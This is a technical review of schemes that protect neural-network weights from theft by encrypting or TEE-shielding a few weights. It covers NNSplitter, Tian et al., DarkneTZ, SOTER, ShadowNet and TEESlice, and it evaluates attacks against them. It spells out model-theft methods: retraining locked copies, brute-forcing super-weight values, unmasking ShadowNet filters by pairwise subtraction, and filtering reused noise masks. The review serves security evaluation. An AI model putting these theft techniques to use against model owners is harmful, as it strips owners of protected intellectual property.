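A thief may be able to repair the stolen copy with ordinary training, without finding the changed weights. Locking moves a few weights along their gradients, which raises the loss, and training moves each weight the opposite way to lower it. Cai and colleagues report no test of this obvious repair.

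The locked VGG-16 classifies fewer than 1% of images correctly, yet adversarial examples made with it cut the original model's accuracy from 71.59% to 37.59%. Encryption does weaken these attacks, since examples made with the true weights are much stronger. But part of the drop in accuracy probably comes from knowledge that remains in the unchanged weights, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge.

### Learning which weights to hide

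A gradient measures each weight separately, at its current value. Later designers searched for sets of weights that do the most damage together.

Tian, Zhou and Duan (2021), in *Probabilistic Selective Encryption of Convolutional Neural Networks for Hierarchical Services*, give each weight in a layer a probability of being important. For each training image, their program switches off weights at random according to those probabilities. It then adjusts the probabilities to make the network's answers as bad as possible, with a penalty for each weight it switches off. The owner encrypts the weights that end up with the highest probabilities by masking them with pseudorandom numbers, and reshapes the result to follow the same bell curve as the rest of the layer so that the encrypted values don't stand out from the others.

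To protect VGG19, the paper's scheme encrypts 8% of the weights in four of the network's 16 convolution layers, the 1st, 2nd, 5th and 9th. In the standard layout, these layers hold about 1.5 million of the 20 million convolution weights, so the scheme encrypts about 0.6% of the convolution weights. The paper's abstract gives this share as 8%, and Min and colleagues also cite the scheme as encrypting 8%. Encrypting the 0.6% lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.24% to the 10% expected from guessing. The best of the simpler selection rules tested in the paper needed to encrypt 40% of the weights in the same four layers.

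The scheme also lets an owner sell access in tiers. With 10% of the weights in the four layers encrypted, the lowest tier decrypts enough of them for 65.41% accuracy, and the higher tiers give 78.65%, 82.58%, 87.33% and the full 91.24%.

*NNSplitter* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2023) hides even fewer weights. A small controller network picks filters in each layer, and an optimiser changes weights inside them to raise the loss. The controller gets a reward when accuracy falls, so it learns which filters matter. The optimiser may change only weights that are almost equal to one chosen value near zero, and the new values must stay within the network's normal range. The device restores the network by writing that single value back into every changed position, so the secret it keeps in a TEE is the value and a list of positions.

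On CIFAR-10, changing 275 of ResNet-18's 11 million weights cut its accuracy from 93.07% to 10%. Changing the same number of randomly chosen weights left it at 91.35%. VGG-11 required changes to 876 of its 28 million weights.

Hiding the list may not be enough if a thief can watch the device run. The ordinary processor computes each layer with the wrong weights, and the TEE then corrects the affected output channels. If the corrected channels go back to ordinary memory, the thief can read a layer's inputs and correct outputs. SEAL encrypts feature maps to prevent the same leak. Whether the attack works here depends on details of the TEE arrangement, which Zhou and colleagues take from an earlier design and don't describe in detail.

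### Why a few weights can wreck a network

Because a convolution reuses each weight across the whole image, one wrong weight corrupts a whole output channel, and the next layer mixes that channel into all of its own outputs. Cai and colleagues found that accuracy fell fastest in their deepest network, which is consistent with errors growing from layer to layer. Most weights hardly matter, though, as the random changes to ResNet-18 show, so the damage depends on which weights are encrypted.

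Language models can be even more fragile. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that setting just one of Llama-7B's roughly seven billion weights to zero cut its average score on seven question-answering and text-completion tests from 70.11% to 35.14%. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, which measures how badly it predicts the next word, rose from 5.67 to 1,211. Removing 7,000 other outlier weights, some of them larger than this "super weight", lowered accuracy by less than one point.

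The super weight is in an early layer, where it multiplies an unusually large input. Each output of such a layer is a sum of inputs times weights,

$$y_j = \sum_k x_k\,w_{jk},$$

and when one input and its weight are both far larger than the rest, their product swamps everything else in the sum. The resulting huge value then passes through the whole model, because each layer adds its output to what came before. Without the super weight, the model favours filler words. Asked to continue "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. After the removal, its first choice was "the", at 9.0%. Putting the huge value back by hand recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must have other effects too.

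Random faults in memory produce a similar pattern. In *Rotated Robustness* (2026), random bit flips in OPT-125M, a small language model, usually did little harm, but five of 100 runs ended with perplexity above 100, and the worst reached 6,442. The severe runs traced back to weights that multiply one input channel, whose value was about 6 while its neighbours stayed within about 0.2. An error in one of those weights does about 30 times as much damage as the same error elsewhere. The method in *SBFA* (2025) chooses the bit deliberately and pushes language models close to random guessing on two standard tests with a single flip. Wang, Larson and colleagues found in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) that the damage from one flip varies with the method used to choose it.

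In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed the super weights that Yu and colleagues had listed for five models, and perplexity rose sharply in all five. But OLMo-7B's accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, so a stolen copy that can't write coherent text may still be able to pick answers. In five other models they zeroed the two largest weights instead, and this had no effect. They conclude that the effect of super weights isn't universal. However, they didn't search those five models with the original method, which looks for spikes in a layer's inputs and outputs, so the experiment shows only that size is a poor way to find super weights.

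A thief could probably recover the super weights if the owner encrypted only those. No model that Yu and colleagues examined had more than six, and they published the positions for common models. In the two instruction-tuned models they checked, the positions were the same as in the base models. A 16-bit weight has only 65,536 possible values, so a thief could try them all and keep the one that gives the lowest perplexity on ordinary text. The value needn't be exact, because Yu and colleagues found that making a super weight somewhat larger could slightly improve accuracy.

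### Repairing the copy by retraining

Tian and colleagues tested retraining by an attacker who had 10% of the training images, or 5,000, and retrained one layer at a time while keeping the others fixed. Accuracy rose from 10% to 55.15%. They counted this as a failed attack because it fell short of the 65.41% that a customer with the lowest permission gets. In another test, the attacker copied the positions of important weights from a different VGG19, trained on other images, and retrained only the weights at those positions. Accuracy reached 39.14%.

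Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned their locked VGG-11, continuing its training, also on 10% of the data, and it reached 48.75% accuracy. Clipping every weight to a narrower range, which requires no retraining, also restored some accuracy, but never as much as 50%.

These scores are suspiciously low. Ren and colleagues reached 49.9% accuracy by training from scratch on just 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. An attacker with five times as many images and more than 99% of the weights should do much better, so the training methods were probably poor. Tian and colleagues' attack is flawed because the damage is spread over four layers, and retraining any one of them leaves the other three broken.

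Retraining only the secret weights can also reduce accuracy. Subramanian and colleagues took intact OLMo models and trained only the 100 to 8,192 largest weights. Accuracy on the science test fell to about 25%, the level expected from guessing. Small coordinated updates to every weight in the attention layers raised OLMo-1B's accuracy from 60.65% to 66.88%. The researchers didn't try to repair a damaged model, but the result suggests that attackers should retrain whole layers even if they know which weights are secret.

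Ahn, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *LoREnc*, ran a more informative test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model. They locked it with NNSplitter's published code, which hid 2,295 of its roughly 870 million weights. They then fine-tuned the locked copy for one pass over the attacker's data and measured how well its images matched their captions, using the CLIP score, a standard measure. The original model scored 0.267 and the locked copy 0.187. Fine-tuning raised the locked copy's score to 0.240 after 100 training samples and restored it to 0.267 after 1,000. With 32 samples per training step, one pass over 1,000 samples takes only about 32 steps.

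| Scheme and model | Secret weights | Original | Locked | Retrained | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, ResNet-101 | about 0.005% | 77.38% | 0.14% | not tested | unknown |
| Tian and colleagues, VGG19 | about 0.8% of convolution weights | 91.24% | 10.00% | 55.15% (5,000 images) | 56% |
| NNSplitter, VGG-11 | 0.003% | 92.39% | 10.78% | 48.75% (5,000 images) | 47% |
| NNSplitter, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | about 0.0003% | 0.267 | 0.187 | 0.240 (100 samples) | 66% |
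| NNSplitter, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | about 0.0003% | 0.267 | 0.187 | 0.267 (1,000 samples) | 100% |

The last two rows warrant caution. Ahn and colleagues were promoting a rival method, which withholds the dominant low-rank part of each weight matrix, and they applied NNSplitter to a kind of model that its designers hadn't tested. NNSplitter's lock was also incomplete, since the rival method lowered the score to 0.118. The CLIP score measures only whether an image fits its caption, so a repaired model could match the original's score and still produce worse images. With 100,000 samples the score fell back to 0.251, perhaps because the longer training pulled the model away from its original state, but a thief could avoid this drop by stopping earlier.

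Even with those doubts, the result is unsurprising. Nobody could train an image generator of this size from scratch on 1,000 samples, so nearly all of the repaired copy's ability must have come from the weights that NNSplitter left readable. Fine-tuning can cancel the damage without recovering the original values, much as retraining restores the pruned networks that Zuo and colleagues cite.

### Who a small lock keeps out

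Hiding a few hundred weights stops casual copying. Zhou and colleagues describe someone who downloads a phone app, extracts the model file and runs it on another device. The copied classifier is no more accurate than guessing. To repair it, that person has to realise why it fails, find suitable data and know how to train a network, which many people who copy apps won't bother to do.

The lock is also more useful when the attacker has no data. Zhou and colleagues assume an attacker with little data, because anyone with plenty could train a competing model. But repairing a model takes far less data than training one, and repairing Stable Diffusion took 1,000 samples. A thief who still has the working device can also use it to label public images. For a language model, almost any text will do as training data. Small locks therefore best suit specialised models, such as a classifier for rare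 medical scans, where even a thousand relevant images are hard to get.

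## Five partial-shielding schemes tested against an attacker with a public model

SEAL's designers, and most designers of schemes that encrypt only a small share of the weights, tested against attackers who had no public model to start from. Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker a public model and ran the same attack on five published schemes that keep part of a network inside a TEE. On average, the attacker closed 82–91% of the gap between the black-box and white-box baselines. They then measured how much of the network had to be hidden to make it safe, and often found that it was 100%.

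These schemes hide weights in a TEE instead of encrypting them on the memory bus, but in both cases the attacker can read some weights and not the rest. Designers split the network because a TEE is slow. On a desktop computer, Intel's SGX processed 1.6 to 7.7 images per second with the whole network inside, while the graphics card processed 103 to 495 without protection. Zhang and colleagues take 30 per second as the minimum for real-time use.

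*TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the study, points out that ordinary graphics cards have no TEE. Some data-centre cards do, but in June 2024 NVIDIA's H100, one of these, cost about $30,000, while a GeForce RTX 4090 cost less than $2,000. So the designer puts a small part of the network in the processor's TEE and sends the rest to an ordinary graphics card, where the device's owner can read it.

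### What each scheme hides

The survey behind the benchmark covers 15 designs from 2018 to 2023. Zhang and colleagues set five of them aside. Three don't try to stop model theft, one needs two TEEs that check each other, and one lost 34% of the model's accuracy on average. They sorted the other ten into five groups by what each design hides, and tested one from each group with the settings its designers used:

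- DarkneTZ keeps the last layer in the TEE. In a ResNet-18 with ten classes, that layer holds about 5,000 of 11 million weights, an encryption ratio of roughly 0.05%.
- Serdab keeps the first four layers in the TEE.
- Magnitude keeps the largest 1% of the weights there, together with the non-linear layers, which replace negative sums with zero and have no weights of their own.
- SOTER picks 20% of the layers at random for the TEE. It multiplies the weights of the other layers by a scaling number, so that the graphics card never sees their true values.
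- ShadowNet keeps only the non-linear layers in the TEE. All the convolution weights go to the graphics card in disguise, with random numbers added and the filters shuffled.

Magnitude, like SEAL, is based on the assumption that the large weights matter most, but it hides individual weights rather than whole rows, and far fewer weights in total. DarkneTZ was known mainly for protecting training data, so a model-theft test partly measures something other than what it was known for.

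SOTER's scaling adds little protection against an attacker who has a public model. If the private weights are close to the public ones, the attacker can closely estimate the scaling number by dividing the typical size of an exposed layer's weights by the typical size of the same layer's weights in the public model.

### How the attack works

Zhang and colleagues ran the retraining attack with a public model's weights in place of the shielded ones, a test the designers of DarkneTZ and Magnitude had not tried on their own schemes. Against Magnitude, the attacker starts from a network in which 99% of the weights come from the victim and 1% from the public model. Against DarkneTZ, every layer except the last comes from the victim.

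The attacker then trains the patched network on the device's outputs. Queries are limited to less than 1% of the training data, which is fewer than 500 images for CIFAR-10. The device returns only a label, the name of the class, without a confidence score. This is realistic for phones, since all 24 popular Android apps that Zhang and colleagues checked returned only labels.

The black-box attacker gets the same public model and may make the same queries, but has none of the victim's weights. Any difference between the two attackers' results therefore comes from the readable part of the network.

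They attacked three networks (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-16), each trained separately on four data sets, for a total of twelve cases. The data sets were CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which each have ten classes of photographs, CIFAR-100, which has a hundred, and UTKFace, a collection of faces each labelled with one of four races. An appendix to the preprint adds eight more cases, using ResNet-34 and VGG-19.

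### How much the attacker recovered

On CIFAR-10, an attacker who can read every weight of a ResNet-18 has a model that is 95.91% accurate. The black-box baseline, with every weight hidden, is 19.88%. When Magnitude protects the largest 1% of the weights, the attacker reaches 89.92%, which is 70 points above that baseline. Under the three-point tolerance that Min and colleagues use, the scheme would pass only if the attacker stayed below about 23%.

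The 70 points must have come from the 99% of the weights that Magnitude leaves on the graphics card, since the black-box attacker also had the few hundred labels and the public model.

The table shows this case for all five schemes, next to the average over the twelve cases. The average accuracies are calculated from the paper's individual results. The last column comes from the paper, where Zhang and colleagues divided each result by the black-box result for the same case and averaged the ratios.

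| Scheme | Hidden from the attacker | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Average accuracy, 12 cases | Multiple of the black-box baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box baseline | nothing | 95.91% | 84.2% | 4.28 |
| DarkneTZ | last layer | 87.55% | 78.3% | 3.92 |
| Serdab | first four layers | 93.94% | 78.8% | 4.03 |
| Magnitude | largest 1% of weights | 89.92% | 76.0% | 3.91 |
| SOTER | random 20% of layers | 92.61% | 73.1% | 3.76 |
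| ShadowNet | no weights, but all disguised | 91.58% | 78.2% | 4.28 |
| Black-box baseline | everything | 19.88% | 24.3% | 1.00 |

SOTER, which hides the most, did best of the five schemes, but its average is much closer to the white-box baseline than to the black-box one. Even if an owner knew in advance which scheme would work best in each case and used it, the attacker would still get about 3.5 times the black-box accuracy.

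ShadowNet's figure in the last column looks wrong. The table lists 4.28 times the baseline, the same as for an unprotected network, but ShadowNet's twelve results average 3.98. The other four schemes' multiples match their results. Zhang and colleagues call ShadowNet the weakest of the five, partly because its reported average equals the unprotected network's. With the corrected figure, it falls between DarkneTZ and Serdab. However, it gave the attacker the highest accuracy in five of the twelve cases, more than any other scheme. The unprotected network's multiple is 4.24 in the introduction and 4.28 in the table, but this difference doesn't affect the argument.

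Li and colleagues ran more experiments for the extended version and got much the same results. The attacks reached 3.85 to 4.56 times the black-box baseline, compared with 4.57 times with no protection.

Retraining works better in some cases than in others. On AlexNet with STL-10, the attacker reached only 37.60% accuracy against SOTER, compared with 76.55% for the original model. The clearest exceptions are two ResNet-34 cases in which Magnitude hid 1% of the weights. The attacker reached 14.31% on CIFAR-10, where the black-box baseline was 12.07%, and 45.87% on UTKFace, where the baseline was 46.16%. By the usual condition, hiding 1% of the weights was enough in these two cases.

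Those two results are weak evidence of protection. Shielding the same 1% failed badly on the same network with CIFAR-100, where the attacker reached 74.68% out of a possible 80.85%, and on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10. An attacker who holds 99% of a 91%-accurate classifier and ends up near guessing probably had too few labeled images to repair the damage. A few thousand might well have been enough, but Zhang and colleagues report no such run.

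They also don't report the patched network's accuracy before any training, so the recovered share as defined earlier can't be calculated for any of the five schemes.

### Undoing ShadowNet's disguise

ShadowNet requires a different attack because it leaves none of its convolution weights unmasked. For a layer with 64 filters, the scheme draws 13 random masks, each the size of a filter, and adds one of them to each filter. It then shuffles the 64 masked filters together with the 13 masks and sends all 77 to the graphics card.

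Sixty-four filters share 13 masks. The attacker can exploit this by taking all 77 items, masked filters and masks together, and subtracting them from one another in all 2,926 possible pairs. When a pair contains a masked filter and its mask, subtracting the mask leaves the original filter. For example, if the mask begins (3.10, −7.40) and the masked filter begins (3.12, −7.45), the original filter begins (0.02, −0.05).

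The attacker can tell which subtractions worked because the masks vary far more than the weights. The difference is large and noisy unless the masks cancel, in which case its variance falls below 0.01, the threshold that Zhang and colleagues used. Subtracting two filters that share a mask also passes this check, but it yields only the difference between the filters, so the attacker has to discard these results.

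The attacker then recovers the order of the filters by comparing each recovered filter with every filter in the same layer of the public model and giving it the position of the closest match. This put more than 95% of the filters in the correct position. The main text describes the result as recovering 95% of the obfuscated weights, but according to the appendix, the subtraction recovers the filters' values and the 95% refers to their positions.

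The matching works only because training on the private data changed the filters so little that nearly every one still resembled the public filter it came from more than any other public filter. Without a closely related public model, an attacker would have the correct filters but not their order. The weakness isn't limited to ShadowNet, since *GROUPCOVER* (2024) reports that an attacker can recover about 97% of the secret model from TEE-shielded networks.

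### Adversarial examples and training data

A thief may want the copy mainly as a tool for attacking the original. Zhang and colleagues made adversarial examples on each substitute model and counted how many also fooled the victim. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the black-box attacker's examples worked 9.12% of the time. With Magnitude or SOTER in place, 99.73% of them worked, and with DarkneTZ or ShadowNet all of them did. (The paper's column for Serdab repeats the figures from a different table, evidently a copying error.)

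That is much worse for the owner than the roughly 20% reported for SEAL. Magnitude hides far less than SEAL, and its attacker had a public model, so we can't tell from these tests which difference mattered more. In 18 of the 20 cases, more than 80% of the adversarial examples made against Magnitude fooled the victim. The exceptions were again ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 and on UTKFace.

The benchmark also includes membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether an image was in the owner's training set. Networks tend to be more confident about images they have trained on. The ResNet-18 that Zhang and colleagues built for this test classified all of its CIFAR-10 training images correctly but only 85.05% of new ones, so it had memorised a good deal. The attacker trains a small classifier to spot the difference in confidence, using the substitute model's scores as a stand-in for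 the victim's. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

With no protection, the attacker was correct about 69% of the time on average. ShadowNet didn't lower that figure. Serdab lowered it to 67%, DarkneTZ to 64%, Magnitude to about 63% and SOTER to 58%. SOTER was the best in seven of the twelve cases. The attacker gains less here than in the theft test, but an owner of medical or face data might care about these gains more.

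### The search for a safe share

An owner could hide more than 1% of the weights, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the attacks with increasing shares of each network hidden and recorded the smallest share at which the attacker did no better than the black-box baseline. For Magnitude, they list settings of 0, 1, 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 and 100% of the weights. For the schemes that hide whole layers, they moved the boundary one layer or block at a time. They left out ShadowNet because the share it hides can't be adjusted.

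They measured the hidden share in arithmetic operations rather than in weights, to find out how much work the slow TEE would have to do. The two shares can differ a lot, because a weight in an early convolution layer multiplies many more pixels than one in a late layer and so adds more arithmetic. ResNet-34's results for Magnitude contain seven different values, which probably correspond to the seven settings above zero. If so, hiding 1% of the weights put about 5% of the arithmetic in the TEE, hiding 10% put 20% there, and hiding 90% put 95% there.

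| What the owner hides | Average share of arithmetic needed to stop theft | Lowest of 12 cases | Cases that needed 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layers, as in DarkneTZ | 82.13% | 37.46% | 8 |
| First layers, as in Serdab | 94.88% | 38.55% | 11 |
| Largest weights, as in Magnitude | 90.60% | 61.48% | 6 |
| Random layers, as in SOTER | 95.42% | 60.69% | 10 |

In 35 of the 48 combinations, only shielding the whole network was enough. The other 13 follow no pattern that an owner could use in advance. Hiding the last layers of AlexNet required shielding 39.44% of the arithmetic with STL-10 and UTKFace, but 100% with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With STL-10, the same method required shielding 100% on ResNet-18 and VGG-16.

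Magnitude's results, with the two networks from the preprint's appendix added, show how widely the answer varies even for a single rule.

| Share of arithmetic Magnitude had to hide | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 81% | 91% | 100% | 72% |
| ResNet-18 | 100% | 95% | 100% | 61% |
| VGG-16 | 100% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-34 | 20% | 95% | 100% | 5% |
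| VGG-19 | 100% | 68% | 100% | 68% |

On STL-10, everything had to be hidden for all five networks, while on UTKFace the share ranged from 5% to 100%. UTKFace is often the easiest to protect, perhaps because a black-box attacker already gets about 46% on it. With only four classes, the exposed weights can improve on that result by less.

A figure of 100% means that none of the smaller settings tested passed. Those settings were widely spaced, so the real threshold for Magnitude could lie anywhere above the largest partial setting that Zhang and colleagues tried. They also don't give the value of their tolerance, $\Delta$. A strict tolerance, combined with scores that vary from run to run, would raise some of these results to 100%. Neither problem could explain the gap between an average of 90% and the 1% that Magnitude's designers recommend.

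Splitting the network saves little time when that much of it is hidden. Zhang and colleagues put the TEE's speed at about a thirtieth of the graphics card's. If running the whole network inside the TEE takes 30 units of time, running 90.6% of it there and the rest on the graphics card takes 0.906 × 30 + 0.094, or about 27.3 units, which saves 9% before counting the time spent moving data between the two. Similarly, when a memory encryption engine is a quarter as fast as the bus, encrypting all the traffic makes memory 4 times slower than normal, and encrypting 90% of it still makes memory 3.6 times slower.

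Protecting the training data requires much less computation in the TEE. Hiding the last layers reduces membership inference to random guessing with an average of 16.51% of the arithmetic in the TEE, and never more than 24% in the twelve main cases. Hiding the last layers therefore suits DarkneTZ's original purpose, although the single layer its designers chose to hide is not enough. Hiding the largest weights requires an average of 56.05% for the same protection, and hiding the first layers requires 68.46%.

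Zhang and colleagues argue that the five schemes fail because the owner trains the whole network on private data before deciding what to hide. Training adjusts every weight, so whatever the owner leaves readable carries some of what the network learned. Zhang and colleagues have a stake in the older schemes failing because they propose their own, TEESlice, which trains a separate secret part on top of a public model that is not trained on the private data. The conference reviewers, whose comments appear with the preprint, raised concerns about how TEESlice encrypts its data but not about the attacks on the other five schemes.

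### A weak baseline and a close public model

The multiples in the paper depend on a black-box attacker with very low accuracy. On CIFAR-10 that attacker scored between 10.9% (VGG-19) and 24.4% (AlexNet), where guessing would give 10%. Ren and colleagues got 49.9% by training a network from scratch on 1,000 labelled images. An attacker who starts from a good public model ought to do better than 20% even with 500 images or fewer, so the black-box training was probably poor.

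If the true baseline for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 were 50%, the five schemes' multiples would drop from 4.4–4.7 to 1.8–1.9. The schemes would still fail, with the attacker about 38 points or more above the baseline. A better attacker would also do better with the exposed weights, so it's hard to say which way the required shares would move. The accuracies are therefore safer to quote than the multiples.

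The small query budget has a similar effect. With tens of thousands of queries, a black-box attacker catches up with one who can read some of the weights, so the readable weights are worth less. Zuo and colleagues' black-box attacker reached about 75% with 45,000 labelled images. Measured against that result, the five schemes would fail on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 by 13 to 19 points. If the black-box attacker also had a public model, the gap might nearly close, and some partial schemes might pass.

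How far the findings apply to other owners depends mostly on the public model. Zhang and colleagues started every victim model from a public model and gave the attacker the corresponding one. They did not test a victim trained from random weights, for which the attacker would have no public starting model to download. They also did not rerun the attack with random numbers in place of the shielded weights, which would have shown how much of the attacker's success came from the public weights and how much from the exposed ones.

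The public weights may hardly matter for the schemes that hide the least. Replacing DarkneTZ's missing layer means learning about 5,000 numbers with the rest of the network already in place, and a few hundred labels are enough to do much of that, whatever values the attacker starts with. Good guesses at the missing weights should help the attacker much more when the owner hides half the network or more, and they are probably part of the reason the search produced such large hidden shares. An owner whose model was not built from a public one might be able to hide less, but would need to run the attack to find out.

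All five victims are image classifiers with designs published between 2012 and 2016, and a few hundred labels cover a noticeable fraction of what such a network has to learn. The benchmark is too small to show whether the same would hold for a language model with billions of weights, which depends on how much training the model's missing parts need.

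## Training the secret part separately from a public model

Zhang and colleagues blame the earlier schemes' failure on training the whole network before choosing what to hide. When an owner trains a public model further on private data, each weight becomes

$$w_i = w_i^{\text{pub}} + d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the change that training made. If the owner then hides the largest 1% of the weights, an attacker can subtract the public weights from the rest and read 99% of the changes.

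Their own design, TEESlice, reverses the order, an approach they call partition before training. The owner first decides which weights will be secret, then trains only those. The exposed weights stay exactly as downloaded, so $d_i = 0$ for all of them.

Freezing the exposed part can greatly reduce accuracy. eNNclave ran public layers on the graphics card and kept only a private last layer in the TEE. Zhang and colleagues left it out of their benchmark because it lost 34% of the accuracy. One layer at the end can probably do little to adapt the layers before it, so TEESlice adds secret weights throughout the network.

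### Growing and pruning the slices

The owner builds the model in six steps:

1. Download a public network, called the backbone, and freeze its weights. Zhang and colleagues used ResNet-18 in their image tests, even when the model they were replacing was an AlexNet or a VGG-16.
2. Attach slices, which are small trainable blocks. Each slice takes the output of one backbone layer and adds its own result to the input of a later layer. A slice is 18 times smaller than the backbone layer it accompanies.
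3. Train the slices on the private data. Each has an importance number, $\alpha$, that multiplies its output, and the training penalises both wrong answers and size.
4. Delete every slice whose $\alpha$ is below 0.05.
5. Test the accuracy. If it is above 99% of the original model's, save the model, delete a few more of the least important slices and train again. If it isn't, keep training.
6. Put the remaining slices in the TEE and the backbone's convolution layers on the graphics card. The backbone's non-linear layers also run in the TEE, but they account for only about 1.5% of the arithmetic.

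With this method, the owner doesn't have to work out what share of the weights must be hidden to be safe. Every weight trained on private data is in the TEE, however many slices remain after pruning, so the owner only has to weigh accuracy against speed when deciding how much to prune.

In the extended study by Li and colleagues, five of the 20 hybrid models fall below the 99% limit, and all five replaced a ResNet-18 or ResNet-34. The worst replaced a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 and scored 76.53%, compared with 81.00% for the original. The average loss is 0.34% excluding AlexNet, whose hybrid replacements often did better than the original because their ResNet-18 backbone is a stronger network. The claim of no accuracy loss is fair on average, but an owner with a strong original model can expect to lose a few points on harder tasks.

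### Hiding the traffic between the TEE and the graphics card

The slices would leak if the TEE and the graphics card exchanged their intermediate results (the features) in readable form. Leaving out the non-linear layers, the input to the next backbone layer is

$$h_{i+1} = L_i(h_i) + \alpha A(h_p),$$

where $L_i$ is a public layer, $A$ is a secret slice and $h_p$ is the slice's input. Someone watching the graphics card would see $h_p$, $h_i$ and $h_{i+1}$ and could compute $L_i(h_i)$ with the public weights. Subtracting that leaves the slice's output for a known input. With enough such pairs, the attacker could solve for the slice's weights, much as an attacker could solve for SEAL's weights if the feature maps were readable.

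Copying a small secret part takes very few pairs. *VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied a related setting, in which a company trains a private add-on for a public language model on someone else's data. Using the features of 32 samples, the data's owner built a copy that matched the real add-on's answers on 99.2% of test inputs in a sentiment task. A model that the owner trained alone matched on at most 92.2%, so the task was already easy. On the hardest of the four tasks, the copies matched on 83–93% of inputs, compared with at most 72% for a model trained alone.

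TEESlice masks the features with a one-time pad. The TEE rounds each feature to an 8-bit integer $\hat h$, adds a random number $r$ and takes the sum modulo a large prime $p$. The graphics card applies its layer $g$ to the masked value. Because $g$ only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, $g(\hat h + r) = g(\hat h) + g(r)$, so the TEE can subtract $g(r)$ to get $g(\hat h)$.

For example, let the layer multiply by 3, with $\hat h = 5$, $r = 99$ and $p = 101$. The TEE adds $\hat h$ and $r$ to get 104, and sends the remainder after division by $p$, which is 3. The card returns 9. The TEE subtracts $3 \times 99 = 297$ to get −288, and takes the remainder, which is 15, the correct answer. Someone watching the bus learns nothing about $\hat h$ from the 3, because any true value could have produced it with some mask. $p$ has to be larger than the range of possible outputs, since the TEE recovers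 each output only up to a multiple of $p$.

The device's owner could also make the graphics card return false results, for instance to feed chosen values into the slices. TEESlice checks for this at intervals with Freivalds' algorithm. For a layer with weights $W$, the TEE draws a secret random vector $s$ and computes $Ws$ in advance. When the card returns $y$ for an input $h$, the TEE checks that $y \cdot s = h \cdot (Ws)$. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this takes about 2,000 multiplications, compared with a million to recompute $y$, and a false $y$ almost never passes.

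### The cost of fresh masks

Each mask requires computing $g(r)$, which takes as much arithmetic as running the backbone layer. Zhang and colleagues leave this to the model's provider or to the TEE in an offline phase, and their breakdown of the running time doesn't include it. If the TEE prepares the masks, it still does the backbone's work, but in advance. That suits a phone that recognises a few faces a day and has hours to prepare, but not a camera that classifies images continuously.

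To save time, designers of similar systems for language models have had the TEE prepare a small set of masks once, say ten, and mix them in random proportions for each use. With Llama-3 8B and a 128-token prompt, this cut the wait for the first word from 187 seconds to 3.61. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) showed in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* that this method is unsafe. Every mixture of the ten masks lies in the same ten-dimensional subspace, while the masked data has thousands of dimensions. An attacker who collects slightly more than ten masks can work out that subspace and filter it out, leaving the data almost intact.

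Saini and colleagues broke simulated versions of other designs but didn't attack TEESlice, which, as its designers describe it, uses a new mask each time. An owner who reused masks to save time would probably expose the features and therefore the slices. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) lists two other attacks, both of which compare disguised weights with a public model. Neither applies to TEESlice, because the weights on the graphics card are the public ones.

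### How much a thief gained

Zhang and colleagues ran the same theft test on TEESlice as on the five earlier schemes. Against TEESlice, the attacker's accuracy averaged 1.23 times the black-box baseline, compared with about four times against the earlier schemes. The averages in the table's last column are calculated from their individual results.

| Attacker's position | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Average of 12 cases |
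|---|---|---|
| White-box baseline | 95.91% | 84.2% |
| SOTER, the best earlier scheme | 92.61% | 73.1% |
| TEESlice, backbone and slice layout known | 31.40% | 29.1% |
| TEESlice, only the backbone known | 25.63% | 31.2% |
| Black-box baseline | 19.88% | 24.3% |

TEESlice fails in seven of the 12 cases under Min and colleagues' three-point tolerance. The attacker scored 16 points above the black-box baseline on VGG-16 with CIFAR-10, which is odd because the exposed weights are public and shouldn't help an attacker.

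The five-point gap more likely comes from the black-box baseline. An attacker who knows only which backbone the owner used is also a black-box attacker, with just a public ResNet-18 and some queries. This attacker averaged 31.2%, slightly more than the one who also knew where the slices were. The baseline attacker started instead from a public copy of whichever network TEESlice replaced, which was sometimes a weaker starting point. Even when both attackers started from a ResNet-18, their scores differed by up to 11 points, so the test is too noisy for a five-point gap to be conclusive.

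Attackers who could read the weights exposed by earlier schemes did better by at least 40 points, a gap too large to be noise. When Zhang and colleagues raised the number of queries on CIFAR-100 to as many as 30,000, they still found no significant difference between TEESlice and the black-box baseline. Membership inference against TEESlice was no better than random guessing.

On average, TEESlice put 4.95% of the arithmetic in the TEE, compared with the 82–95% that earlier schemes needed to stop theft, but the saving in time was smaller. The TEESlice version of ResNet-18 classified 47 to 65 images per second. This was about six to eight times as many as with the whole network in the TEE, but less than a quarter of the 289 on an unprotected graphics card. The slices took 40% of the running time, moving data between the TEE and the card took 36%, and the backbone's own convolutions took only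 3%.

The choice of backbone also accounts for part of the reported average speed-up of 18 times. TEESlice ran up to 47 times faster than a fully shielded VGG-16, but it replaced VGG-16 with ResNet-18, which needs far less arithmetic.

### The version for language models

For large language models, Li and colleagues use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) layers as the slices. LoRA, a common way to adapt a model with little compute, freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two narrow matrices beside it, so that an input $h$ gives $hW + hAB$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the narrow matrices have a width (rank) of 8, the layer adds about 66,000 weights to $W$'s 16.8 million. The owner prunes the LoRA layers whose weights have the smallest total size, because importance numbers are hard to train in such large models.

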